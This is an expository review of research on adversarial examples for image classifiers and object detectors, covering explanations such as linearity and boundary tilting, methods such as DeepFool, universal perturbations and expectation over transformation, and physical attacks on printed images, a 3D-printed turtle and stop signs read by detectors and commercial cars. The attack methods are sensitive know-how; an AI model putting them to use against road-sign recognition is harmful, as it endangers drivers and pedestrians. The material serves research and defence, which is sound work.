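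The hypothesis predicts that gap, because the softmax classifier is linear and the RBF network isn't. Still, 54.3% is far above the 11% that would result from nine equally likely wrong labels. The RBF network also matched the softmax classifier's label 53.6% of the time, which Goodfellow's team read as a sign that the RBF network has a strong linear component. The agreement might also mean that some digits resemble each other, so that any model tends to label an altered 4 as a 9. Goodfellow's team accepted that linearity did not explain all the shared mistakes.

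Later measurements also indicated that the errors lie in broad regions. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that adversarial examples transferring between two MNIST networks filled a space of about 25 dimensions. In any direction from a digit, the distance to a model's decision boundary was on average larger than the distance between two models' boundaries, so the boundaries of different models were in nearly the same place. This explains why adversarial examples transfer, but it doesn't show that linearity caused the boundaries to be so close.

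### Three objections to linearity

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, thought the linear explanation's arithmetic proved little. The shift εmn grows with the number of pixels, but so does the score w·x that the shift has to overcome, so the ratio between them stays the same. They enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and trained a linear SVM at each size. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7%. Making them misclassify 99% of the digits took an L2 perturbation of 4.6 for the small digits and 31 for the large ones. That is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so having fifty times as many pixels did not make the digits noticeably easier to alter.

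Enlarging an image of a digit adds pixels but no detail, since neighbouring pixels have nearly the same value. The test therefore rules out pixel count alone as the cause, but it doesn't show whether images with more independent detail are easier to attack.

Their next objection was a counterexample, a linear classifier with 10,000 input dimensions and no adversarial examples. They made two classes of 100 by 100 pixel images. The left half was random noise in both classes, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class separated them perfectly and ignored the left half. An attacker has to turn the whole right half mid-grey to reach the SVM's decision boundary, and a person would also see that image as halfway between the classes.

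Linearity in high dimension is therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples. On Tanay and Griffin's account it isn't necessary either, since a curved boundary can also run close to the data. They admitted that their example is very artificial, and Goodfellow's team had claimed only that a linear model *can* have adversarial examples. But the team's explanation gave no way to tell in advance which data sets would be affected.

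Tanay and Griffin also thought that the errors of linear models looked like a different phenomenon from those of deep networks. The perturbations that fool a linear classifier on MNIST are visible and resemble the average 3 minus the average 7, whereas those that fool GoogLeNet, the network in the panda example, are invisible and look like noise. This is the weakest of their objections, because the comparison changes the data set along with the model. On MNIST alone, Szegedy and colleagues had fooled a linear classifier and a small network with perturbations of almost equal size (0.062 and 0.058).

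### Boundaries that lean towards the data

Their alternative is easiest to picture as a wall between two groups of points on a sheet of paper. The wall can stand upright or lean until it lies almost flat against the paper. It crosses the paper along the same line either way, so it separates the groups equally well. But when it leans, every point on the sheet is close to it.

Like the sheet, natural images vary a great deal in some directions of the input space and hardly at all in others. Tilting the boundary along a direction z in which the images hardly vary reduces accuracy only slightly, if at all, so the tilt would not show up in the test error.

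For a flat boundary the effect is easy to calculate. Let θ be the angle by which the boundary's perpendicular leans towards z. If the images don't vary along z at all, increasing the angle from θ₁ to θ₂ changes no labels and multiplies every image's distance to the boundary by cos θ₂ / cos θ₁. If they vary slightly and follow a normal distribution, the share of images whose label changes is

(1/π)·[arctan(s·tan θ₂) − arctan(s·tan θ₁)],

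where s is the spread of the images along z divided by their spread across the original boundary. Tanay and Griffin give the case s = 0.001, with a tilt from 9° to 81°. Only 0.2% of the labels change, yet the boundary is now about six times closer. As the angle approaches 90°, the distance approaches zero.

MNIST has directions like this. Gilmer and colleagues later placed a flat boundary across one of them and found that only about one digit in 10,000 fell on the wrong side, although the average digit was 0.084 from the boundary in L2 distance. The nearest errors of their trained network were 1.3 away, so tilting could put errors much closer than they actually are.

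Tanay and Griffin attributed the boundary's tilt to overfitting. They measured the tilt as the angle between a trained boundary and that of the nearest-centroid classifier, which picks the class whose average image is closer. In one test they replaced 5% of the black-and-white toy images with pure noise. An SVM with suitable regularisation (a penalty that discourages overfitting) had a boundary 3° from the nearest-centroid one. An SVM that had to classify every training image correctly had a boundary 87° away. It was fooled by barely visible, noise-like perturbations much like those that fool GoogLeNet. On the MNIST 3s and 7s, weakening the regularisation over seven settings raised the angle from 4° to 83°. Test error was lowest at an intermediate setting, and the extra tilt beyond that only helped fit the training digits.

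They proposed that deep networks suffer from a nonlinear form of the same overfitting, and added that nobody yet knew how to regularise deep networks properly. All their experiments used linear classifiers, so their proposal about deep networks was a guess. Overfitting also does not easily explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks that had no training images in common.

But the tilt may not require overfitting. When Tanay and Griffin rescaled the pixels so that each varied equally, the SVM's test error fell to 1.2%, yet its boundary was tilted by about 86°. The rescaling had magnified pixels at the edge of the image that hardly change, and the SVM gave them large weights. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) later adopted the tilt explanation without the overfitting, conjecturing that training on adversarial examples helps because it removes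 the tilt along directions of low variance.

### Inputs unlike anything in the training data

A related hypothesis is that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold. A classifier learns only from natural images, so it may be unreliable on inputs off the manifold, even those very close to it. Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, compared this to training a model on MNIST and testing it on photographs of house numbers.

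One test of whether adversarial examples are unlike natural images used a PixelCNN, a model that estimates how probable a picture is, one pixel at a time. It was trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, without any classifiers or attacks. It typically rated adversarial examples as several orders of magnitude less likely than ordinary pictures, although no pixel value had changed by more than 8/255. This could also explain why adversarial examples made for one classifier often fool others. Classifiers trained on the same collection lack examples of the same kinds of picture, so they are all likely to fail on them.

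Random noise is a problem for the view that classifiers fail on adversarial examples because those examples lie off the data manifold. Song and colleagues found that random changes of the same size also pushed pictures out of the distribution, yet reduced accuracy far less. They suggested that many networks share a bias that makes them handle random changes well. If so, being off the manifold doesn't explain the errors, and the bias needs explaining instead.

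They also used the idea to build a defence that slightly alters each picture to make it more probable before classifying it. Against the strongest attack they tried on CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy from 32% to 70%. The hypothesis predicts such an improvement, but altering the picture might disrupt a precisely chosen perturbation whatever the cause of the errors.

An earlier test by Goodfellow and colleagues had provided evidence against the idea that unfamiliar inputs are the trouble. If they were, a model that learns what digits look like, and not just how to tell them apart, should be harder to fool. The generative model they tested misclassified only 0.88% of ordinary MNIST digits, but 97.5% of those altered with ε = 0.25. They acknowledged that some other generative model might do better.

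Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, gave the hypothesis a geometric form. If natural images fill only a few dimensions of a space with thousands, then most directions lead off the manifold, and a boundary that classifies the manifold well can still be wrong just beside it. (Gilmer and colleagues had by then found errors on the manifold itself, in artificial data, so being off it cannot be the whole story.)

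### Putting a cap on stretching

Szegedy's team had suggested penalising each layer's largest singular value, the most that it can stretch a difference, but had not tried it. Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, did something similar. After each ordinary training step, they adjusted every hidden layer's weight matrix W by

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW,

with β a small constant. This shrinks singular values above 1 and raises those below it. In their trained networks the values were tightly clustered around 1, while ordinary training had left them widely spread. No hidden layer could now stretch a difference by much, so the product of the layers could not grow with depth.

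The table shows accuracy against the fast gradient sign method for large convolutional networks. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Data and network | Unaltered | Perturbation about 1/100 of the picture's length | About 1/45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.6% | 76.6% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10, Parseval | 96.3% | 81.8% | 69.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 79.7% | 44.6% | 34.5% |
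| CIFAR-100, Parseval | 80.7% | 55.4% | 41.2% |

The cap helped and did not reduce ordinary accuracy. But most of the errors remained, even against a one-step attack. If stretching in the hidden layers were the main cause, removing it should have removed most of them. The test is imperfect because the method controls the last layer only with ordinary weight decay, so that layer can still stretch differences.

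Another result suggests that networks can become robust in more than one way. On CIFAR-10, a fully connected Parseval network was about as robust as one trained on fast-gradient examples. The Parseval network's fourth layer used 56% of its available dimensions to represent the pictures, while the same layer in the network trained on fast-gradient examples used 0.4%. Cisse and colleagues called this intriguing but did not pursue it further.

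### Regularisation, noise and averaging

Adversarial examples might arise because ordinary training regularises too little, or because each network has quirks that averaging many networks would remove. Goodfellow and colleagues tested several versions of these explanations on MNIST with ε = 0.25, the perturbation size at which a maxout network had misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits.

Averaging the predictions of several networks gave little protection. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks, each trained from a different random start, misclassified 91.1% of the digits altered to fool the whole ensemble and 87.9% of those altered to fool only one member. If the errors were specific to that one network, the other eleven should have corrected them.

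Training on noisy digits was no better. A network trained with every pixel randomly raised or lowered by ε misclassified 86.2% of adversarial examples, and one trained with random changes of any size up to ε misclassified 90.4%. The linear case explains this because random noise has an average dot product of zero with any list of weights, so it rarely gives the network a difficult example to learn from.

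They also penalised the total size of the first layer's weights, the quantity that ε multiplies in a linear classifier. Even a coefficient of 0.0025 was too strong and left the network with over 5% error on its training digits. Smaller coefficients let the network learn but brought no benefit.

These results are evidence against the idea that deep networks have adversarial examples because of a general lack of regularisation, but they don't contradict Tanay and Griffin's finding that regularisation matters for a linear SVM. Tanay and Griffin also found that the usual penalty stops working when it doesn't act directly on pixel values, as in the rescaling experiment. In a deep network, most weights act on features computed from the pixels.

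### Measuring the distance to the boundary

Much of this debate used perturbations larger than they needed to be. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, set out to find the shortest ones. For a linear classifier with two classes and score f(x) = w·x + b, the distance to the boundary is |f(x)|/‖w‖, and the shortest perturbation that reaches it is

r = −f(x)·w/‖w‖².

DeepFool treats a network as linear around the picture, with the gradient in place of w, and takes this step. It then recalculates the gradient at the new point and repeats until the label changes. With more than two classes, it estimates the distance to each rival class and moves toward the nearest. Finally, it lengthens the perturbation by 2% to make sure it crosses the boundary.

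The table gives the average L2 norm of the perturbation as a share of the picture's L2 norm. For the fast gradient sign method, the researchers used the smallest ε that fooled the network on 90% of the pictures.

| Network and data | Test error | DeepFool | Search of 2013 | Fast gradient sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1% | 20% | 25% | 100% |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.7% | 11% | 12% | 39% |
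| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 2.3% | 2.4% | 12% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 22.6% | 3.0% | 3.9% | 13% |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 42.6% | 0.27% | not measured | 3.5% |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 31.3% | 0.19% | not measured | 4.7% |

The results are mixed for the linear explanation. DeepFool usually needed fewer than three rounds, as one would expect if networks are nearly linear over the short distance to the boundary. But they are not nearly linear over longer distances. On some data sets, the network still classified some pictures correctly when the fast gradient sign method used a very large ε, whereas a linear classifier would eventually have misclassified them all. The gap between the methods in the table looks enormous partly because the fast gradient sign method is designed to keep the L-infinity change small, while the table uses L2. Measured in L-infinity on MNIST and CIFAR-10, its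 perturbations were two to three times as large as DeepFool's.

Greater accuracy did not reliably put a network's errors further from the inputs it classified correctly. GoogLeNet was more accurate than CaffeNet but had closer errors, and so did the more accurate of the two CIFAR-10 networks. On MNIST, the more accurate network's errors were further away.

### One perturbation for most pictures

Until 2016, attackers computed a new perturbation for every picture. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single perturbation that would work on most pictures. Their algorithm starts with a perturbation v of zero and goes through a set of pictures. Whenever v fails to change a picture's label, the algorithm uses DeepFool to find the shortest addition that does, and adds it to v. If v then exceeds the size limit, the algorithm brings it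 back within the limit. It goes through the set repeatedly until v fools the network on the desired share of the pictures.

They built v from 10,000 ImageNet training pictures and tested it on 50,000 new ones. It could change each pixel value by at most 10 on the 0-to-255 scale, two and a half times today's standard limit. The perturbation changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of the predicted labels, depending on which of six networks they attacked. These figures include labels that were wrong to begin with. For GoogLeNet, a perturbation built from only 500 pictures still changed more than 30% of the labels, although 500 pictures cannot cover all 1,000 classes.

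Many of these perturbations also worked on other networks. The perturbation made for VGG-19 changed more than half of the labels assigned by each of the other five networks, and the lowest rate for any pair of networks was 39%.

On CaffeNet, the universal perturbation changed 85% of the labels, while a random perturbation of the same L2 length, about 4% of the average picture's, changed 10%. To find out why, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took many pictures and computed the shortest perturbation that would change each one's label. This perturbation meets the classifier's decision boundary at a right angle, so it shows which way the boundary faces there. For a linear classifier with two classes, these directions would all lie along one line. If the boundary faced unrelated ways near different pictures, the directions would spread evenly over the whole space. CaffeNet fell between these cases,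 with most of the directions concentrated in a small part of the space. Random perturbations built from the 100 main directions changed nearly 38% of the labels on new pictures.

This partly confirmed Goodfellow and colleagues' prediction that perturbations should carry over from one picture to another because the direction matters more than the exact point. But a network has more than one direction that causes errors. Running the algorithm on the same pictures in five different orders gave five universal perturbations that were almost perpendicular to each other. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports that, around individual test images, the distance to the boundary grows smoothly as the search takes in more dimensions, with most of the growth in the first few.

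### Where the hypotheses stood

The table compares the hypotheses with the main observations available by the end of 2017. "Partly" means that a hypothesis is consistent with an observation, or explains some cases of it, but does not predict it in general.

| Hypothesis | Errors lie close | Transfer | Linear models affected | Random noise harmless | Universal directions | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
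| Pockets | Assumed | No | No | Yes | No | No reason for pockets to form |
| Too much linearity | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some linear classifiers with many inputs have no adversarial examples |
| Boundary tilting | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Tested only on linear classifiers, and overfitting does not fit transfer |
| Off the data manifold | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No | Random noise also leaves the manifold |
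| Large singular values | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Capping them left most of the errors |
| Too little regularisation or averaging | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | Ensembles and training on noise barely helped |

The linear explanation does best in the table, which may be why Tanay and Griffin could describe it in 2016 as the generally accepted explanation even while attacking it. But it could not be used to predict which data sets would be affected. Boundary tilting came closer to predicting this but did not convincingly explain transfer. Researchers kept proposing new explanations. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, mentions one in which training stops moving the boundary away from an image once the network classifies it correctly, which leaves the image close to the boundary.

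Gilmer and colleagues wrote in 2018 that "no consensus has been reached on an explanation". They pointed out that the ideas about linearity, the manifold and singular values all assumed a flaw in the network's design or training. They hypothesized that a small amount of ordinary error might be enough to cause adversarial examples in a space with so many dimensions.

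## 2016 to today: whether the effect survives a change of viewpoint and scale

Nearly all the evidence for these hypotheses came from experiments in which researchers gave the network the altered image as a file, with every pixel value exactly as the search had set it. A camera adds noise, blurs fine detail and views an object from a slightly different position in each frame. If these changes were enough to restore the correct classification, adversarial examples would still need explaining, but they would be fragile errors that rarely occurred outside a laboratory.

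### Printing the pictures and photographing them

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, altered ImageNet pictures to fool Inception v3, a strong network of the time. They printed the results on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone, under ordinary indoor light and from roughly straight on. Codes in the corners of each page let a program cut out each picture, straighten it and restore its original size. They took no steps to help the perturbations survive being printed and photographed.

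Three methods produced the pictures. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step. The basic iterative method, which is close to projected gradient descent, takes repeated steps of one grey level. The least-likely-class method takes the same small steps towards the label with the lowest predicted probability, so the network might label a dog as an aeroplane.

To measure what the camera did, they introduced the destruction rate, the share of adversarial images that the network classifies correctly again after a transformation T. Let C(X) be 1 if the network labels the picture X correctly and 0 if it doesn't. For n pictures X₁ to Xₙ with altered versions X′₁ to X′ₙ, the rate is

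d = Σₖ C(Xₖ)·[1 − C(X′ₖ)]·C(T(X′ₖ)) / Σₖ C(Xₖ)·[1 − C(X′ₖ)].

The rate is the share of adversarial pictures that the network gets right again after they are printed and photographed. It includes only pictures that the network got right before the adversarial change and wrong after it. The table gives the rates for randomly chosen pictures, and each rate is based on at most 102 pictures.

| Budget, in grey levels out of 255 | One step | Basic iterative | Least likely class |
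|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12.5% | 40.4% | 72.2% |
| 8 | 33.3% | 52.1% | 86.3% |
| 4 | 46.7% | 52.4% | 90.3% |
| 2 | 61.1% | 71.7% | 82.1% |

The least-likely-class method was the most effective attack on the image files but the least effective on photographs of the printed images. At a budget of 16, it cut the network's accuracy to 1% on the files, but accuracy on the photographs was 60%. With the one-step method, accuracy was 36% on both. The network labelled 70% to 80% of the photographs of unaltered pictures correctly, so printing and photographing alone caused some of the remaining errors. At a budget of 4, today's standard for ImageNet, the least-likely-class perturbations had almost no effect after printing and photographing. Accuracy on the photographs was 75.8%, against 76.8% for unaltered pictures.

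Kurakin and colleagues attributed the difference to how fine the perturbations are. The one-step method moves every value up or down by the full amount allowed. Repeated small steps can reverse direction between rounds, so many values end up inside the limit, and the final pattern is subtle and depends on exact pixel values. A camera mixes the light from neighbouring points on the page. If one pixel is made five levels brighter and the next five levels darker, the two changes cancel, but a change shared by a whole patch of pixels survives in the photograph.

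In tests of single transformations, changing the brightness or contrast stopped fewer than 5% of the one-step and basic iterative examples from being misclassified, and fewer than 20% of the least-likely-class ones. These changes mostly preserve the differences between neighbouring pixels. Blur, noise and JPEG compression could stop 80% to 90% of the examples from the iterative methods from being misclassified.

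A repeat of the experiment used only altered pictures that the network had misclassified with at least 80% confidence. For the one-step method at a budget of 16, the destruction rate fell from 12.5% to 5.1%. Unexpectedly, it rose from 40.4% to 60% for the basic iterative method and from 72.2% to 87.5% for the least-likely-class method. High confidence in a wrong label therefore does not show that the error is robust. The iterative methods seem to reach high confidence through combinations of pixel values that the camera then disturbs.

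### The argument that a moving car need not worry

The phone in these experiments was always at about the same distance and angle. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, July 2017) argued that this left out the most important factor for a self-driving car, which sees a stop sign from a range of distances as it approaches. If a perturbation works only over part of that range, the car will read the sign correctly in most frames, and a majority vote over the frames will give the right answer.

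They mainly attacked YOLO, a widely used detector. Unlike a classifier, which gives one label to a whole picture, a detector finds the objects in a scene, draws a box around each and labels it. They altered 100 cropped photographs of stop signs in three ways, with a much larger budget than usual (51 grey levels for the one-step method). They then printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances. The table shows how many signs the detector found.

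| Printed sign | At 0.5 m | At 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| One step | 57% | 29% |
| Iterative | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS, the search of 2013 | 34% | 33% |

At half a metre, the detector found signs altered by the iterative attack 45% as often as it found unaltered signs. At one and a half metres, this rose to 96%. Lu and colleagues concluded that distance ruins the perturbation.

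The raw figures are less impressive than the ratio. The detector found 29% of the altered signs from close up and 27% from further away, so they did not become easier to detect with distance. The ratio rose because the detector also missed most of the unaltered signs at the greater distance. An A4 sheet at 1.5 metres looks about as large as a full-size stop sign at roughly five metres, and a detector that misses 72% of unaltered signs at that distance is a poor stand-in for the one in a car. The destruction rate, which rose from 32% to 86%, is better evidence for their view. The published numbers fit a count that includes only signs whose unaltered print the detector had found at the same distance, but at 1.5 metres there were only 28 of those.

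The same experiment also produced a counterexample. When Lu and colleagues made the one-step perturbations for a traffic-sign classifier instead of the detector, the patterns were coarser. The detector's success on these signs, relative to clean ones, fell from 70% at 0.5 metres to 23% at 1.5 metres, so a coarse pattern can work better from further away. Lu and colleagues acknowledged this and qualified their claim, saying that a perturbation is most effective at some particular distance.

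They also printed larger signs, though still smaller than real ones, fixed them one at a time to an actual stop sign and drove a car towards it. The detector rarely made mistakes. In one run it mislabelled an altered sign as a sports ball in two frames and labelled it correctly in the rest.

The largest gap in the argument is that these attacks each optimised a single fixed picture, and none was designed to work at more than one distance. Lu and colleagues noticed this and asked whether anyone could construct an example that stays adversarial under most viewing conditions. If not, they thought, adversarial examples might be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

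### Optimising over many views at once

Athalye (2017) answered within days in *Robust adversarial inputs*, a post on OpenAI's website, which agreed that ordinary adversarial examples are fragile. In the post's example, Inception v3 labelled an adversarial photograph of a cat as a desktop computer, but enlarging the image by a factor of 1.002 restored the label "tabby cat". On a picture 300 pixels wide, that enlargement moves the outermost pixels by only about a third of a pixel.

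Athalye then searched for a perturbation that would work at many sizes, using a program that randomly rescaled the picture at every step before passing it to the network. The network classified the resulting picture of a cat as a desktop computer at every size in the chosen range. Adding random rotations, shifts and noise to the search produced a picture that the network also misclassified under those changes.

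Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, set out the general method, called expectation over transformation or EOT. An ordinary targeted search looks for a picture x′ near the original x that makes a chosen wrong label y as probable as possible:

maximise log P(y | x′) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ < ε.

EOT replaces the single picture with the whole range of pictures that the network might receive. Let T be a probability distribution over transformations t, such as rotations and changes of lighting. The search now solves

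maximise E[log P(y | t(x′))] subject to E[d(t(x′), t(x))] < ε,

where E is the average over transformations drawn from T and d is a distance. The limit applies to how different the two objects look after the transformation, because that is what a viewer sees.

Nobody can compute the average over infinitely many views exactly, so at each step the program draws a new random sample of transformations t₁ to tₖ, calculates the gradient for each, and moves x′ along the average gradient. Because the sample changes at every step, x′ can't simply adapt to a fixed set of views.

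In practice Athalye and colleagues turned the limit on distance into a penalty with weight λ:

maximise E[log P(y | t(x′)) − λ·‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖₂].

LAB represents each colour as three numbers, so that the straight-line distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look to a person. Increasing λ makes the change less visible but gives the search less freedom.

For a solid object, x is its texture, the colour pattern that covers the surface, and t produces a picture of the object from some angle. Standard graphics software does this with many complicated operations. But once the pose and lighting are fixed, every pixel of the picture is just a weighted mixture of texture values plus a constant, so

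t(x) = Mx + b.

The matrix M records which parts of the texture appear at which pixels, and b is the background. The gradient for the texture is the gradient for the picture multiplied by the transpose of M, which carries each pixel's gradient back to the part of the surface shown there. A view from below therefore changes only the texture of the underside. M and b differ for every pose, so the software has to recompute them for each new view.

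Athalye and colleagues picked the target labels at random and tested the results on Inception v3 with new transformations. They also had two objects 3D-printed in colour, a turtle with the target label "rifle" and a baseball with the target label "espresso", and took 100 photographs of each while walking around it.

| Test | Target label | Correct label | Correct label, unaltered version |
|---|---|---|---|
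| 1,000 pictures, 1,000 random transformations each | 96.4% | 0.9% | 70.0% |
| 200 textures on ten computer models, 100 random views each | 83.4% | 1.1% | 68.8% |
| Printed turtle, 100 photographs | 82% | 2% | 100% |
| Printed baseball, 100 photographs | 59% | 10% | 100% |

The network labelled 16 of the turtle photographs as neither "rifle", the target, nor a kind of turtle. Its most common label for these was "revolver". These other labels were usually similar to the target, so the pattern had moved the network's output far from the correct class, not just past the nearest boundary.

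For these objects, the effect survives changes of viewing angle. The network almost never recognised the turtle, whichever way up it was. The evidence on distance is more limited, because the simulated camera stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 units from the object, a range of only 20%, and the flat pictures varied in size by a factor of about 1.6, whereas Lu and colleagues had tripled the distance.

An ordinary search examines only one view, so nothing steers it towards a perturbation that also works in others. The fragility seen at a zoom of 1.002 is a property of the errors such a search happens to find. Other errors near a picture can be less delicate, as some found with EOT are. Averaging over views appears to be essential, because even the universal perturbations of 2016, which carry over from one picture to another, did not reliably survive transformations in preliminary experiments by Athalye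 and colleagues.

### Why more views need a larger change

Requiring a perturbation to fool the classifier from one more view can rule out candidates but can't add any, so the smallest perturbation that works from every view either stays the same size or gets larger.

A linear approximation shows how fast the required perturbation can grow with the number of views. Suppose the network is nearly linear around each of k views, and the k gradients of the score with respect to the texture all have length g and are at right angles to one another. The shortest perturbation that shifts the score by M in one view has length M/g. The shortest one that shifts it by M in every view is the sum of the k gradients multiplied by M/g², which has length √k·M/g. A hundred such views would therefore need a perturbation ten times as long as a single view would. Neighbouring views have similar gradients, so the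 real growth should be slower. But if two views' gradients point in opposite directions, no perturbation works in both.

Athalye and colleagues observed the same tendency. An example needed a smaller change to withstand rotations of up to 30° than to withstand rotation, shifting and rescaling together. The average colour distance per pixel was 0.000056 for the flat pictures and 0.0059 for the solid objects, about a hundred times as much. The comparison is rough because they kept λ fixed for the pictures but tried several values for each object. They also noted that no perturbation can withstand every transformation. For example, none would survive if T replaced each pixel with a random value.

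A camera that moves back also loses fine detail, so a pattern has to be coarse to work from far away, and coarse patterns are easier to see. This weakens the claim that people can't see the change. Athalye and colleagues wrote that many of their examples were imperceptible but that others had noticeable alterations, and they required only that a person could still clearly identify the object. Later in 2017, Lu and colleagues examined two versions of the cat from the OpenAI post. They thought most people would miss the slight blurring in the version that withstood rescaling, but that the version that also withstood rotation had obviously been tampered with.

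People still recognize the printed turtle as a turtle, so the network's answer is wrong. But few adversarial changes are both too small to see and effective from every side. Those that work from every side are larger than the limits used in experiments on image files.

### Stop signs, classifiers and detectors

Meanwhile, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) worked on road signs in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They also averaged over many views, but took some of them from photographs of real signs at different distances and angles, because they thought that purely simulated views could miss physical effects. They changed only the surface of the sign and made the changes look like fading, graffiti or abstract art. The changes are plainly visible, but were meant to seem unremarkable to drivers.

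The target was a small classifier that distinguished 17 American road signs with 91% accuracy. In a stationary test, black and white stickers on a real stop sign caused the classifier to label it "Speed Limit 45" in all 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet away. A second test used video filmed from a car moving at up to 20 miles an hour. The stickered sign was misclassified as "Speed Limit 45" in 84.8% of the frames tested, which were every tenth frame of the video. A poster that looked like a faded stop sign fooled the classifier in 100% of the frames tested. The farthest distance in the stationary test was eight times the nearest, a far wider range than in the EOT experiments.

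In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues responded with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. They ran the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the other team's photographs and videos. Both found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones.

They argued that classifying road signs was easier than detecting them, and that the classifier was also easier to attack. Eykholt and colleagues had cropped the sign out of each frame by hand before classifying it. Cropping closely and resizing to 32 by 32 pixels removes most of the variation from distance and slant, so a sign 40 feet away looks much like one 5 feet away. A detector has to find its own box, which rarely fits the sign exactly, so the pattern's position within the box varies. It also works at higher resolution and can use the sign's surroundings as evidence.

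The concern about cropping was partly justified. Eykholt and colleagues later repeated the sticker test with loose, partly random crops, and the share of pictures that received the intended wrong label fell to 70%, though 90% still received some wrong label. For a second classifier, trained mostly on German signs, the figures were 60% and 100%. Careful cropping had therefore helped to produce the intended wrong label, but both classifiers still mislabeled most pictures without it.

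The detector result showed that the signs did not transfer. Eykholt and colleagues had made them for one small classifier, and they did not fool two very different systems. That is weak evidence about signs made for a detector, and Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet produced one.

Lu and colleagues also asked why a pattern would stay adversarial as the distance and two viewing angles vary. The misclassified images near a picture would have to form a continuous three-dimensional set that matches the ways a camera can move. They offered two explanations. One was that the network had learned from pictures of objects seen from many sides, so its errors carried over between views just as its correct answers do. The other, which they preferred, was that close cropping had removed the effect of viewpoint, so there was no such set to explain.

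That answer is hard to defend for the turtle, because no crop can undo the rotation of a solid object. A third possibility is that the order comes from EOT's search, which would not require any special order in the network's errors. A texture has many thousands of adjustable values, and even a few hundred views impose only a few hundred conditions on them. If each view has many perturbations that cause an error, some of them may work in all the views, and EOT searches for those.

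Two months later, three of the four members of Lu's group fooled both detectors in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). They averaged the detector's score over frames from videos filmed while approaching stop signs and searched for a pattern that lowered it. A tiny change was enough to fool the detector in a single photograph, but a pattern that worked in new videos required large and obvious changes. Penalising the size of the change altered the pattern without making it small. When they printed three signs on paper, two fooled Faster R-CNN only occasionally. The detector found the third, which had by far the most extreme pattern, in 37% of frames, compared with 74% for an ordinary sign nearby.

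Lu and colleagues also tried shrinking each picture to half its resolution and enlarging it again. This restored detection of all 10 stop signs that tiny single-view changes had hidden, but of hardly any hidden by the large multi-view patterns. For one of the latter, the number of frames with a detection rose from 1 to 8 out of 110. They suggested that the effects of tiny perturbations add up across many pixels, as in the linear explanation, so any disturbance of the exact pixel values spoils the sum. The network would instead recognise the large patterns much as it recognises ordinary objects, which also survive blurring. This is a conjecture, since they didn't examine what happened inside the networks. If it is right, we may learn little from printed signs about why a change of 4/255 in a digital file is enough to fool a network.

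Attacks on detectors soon became more reliable. *ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018) adapted EOT to Faster R-CNN, which meant making the detector mislabel many overlapping boxes at once. The attack changed only the red part of a stop sign so that people could still read the white letters. In indoor photographs taken from 5 to 40 feet and at angles of up to 60°, the detector labelled one of the signs a person 87% of the time. Weakening the penalty on the size of the change made the sign more robust but also more conspicuous.

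In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues extended their own method in the same way. The table shows the share of video frames in which the detector missed the stop sign.

| Altered sign | Detector | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | YOLO v2, the intended target | 85.6% | 72.5% |
| Stickers | YOLO v2, the intended target | 85% | 63.5% |
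| Poster | Faster R-CNN, by transfer | 85.9% | 40.2% |

By mid-2018, researchers had shown that adversarial examples could fool a detector despite changes in viewpoint and scale, which Lu and colleagues had questioned a year earlier, provided that the attacker knew the detector and could make visible changes. Attacks succeeded less often outdoors, and the drop was largest for a detector that the attacker had not optimised against.

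### Tests on commercial cars

Manufacturers don't publish their networks, so an attacker who wants to fool a real car usually has to rely on transfer from a substitute network. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports the first success of this kind, with altered speed limit signs that consistently misled one commercial system on the road.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest test described here so far, published as *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They borrowed or rented four recent cars from some of the best-selling brands in the United States. They rebuilt three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector, making two versions of each, one per substitute model, and drove the cars past the altered signs in an empty rooftop car park. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise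 speed limit signs, which gave 30 combinations of car, sign and attack version, each tested three times.

| Attack | Transfer rate in the original work | Successful combinations on the four cars |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers from Eykholt's group, 2018 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| A method of 2019 | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| A method of 2022 | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

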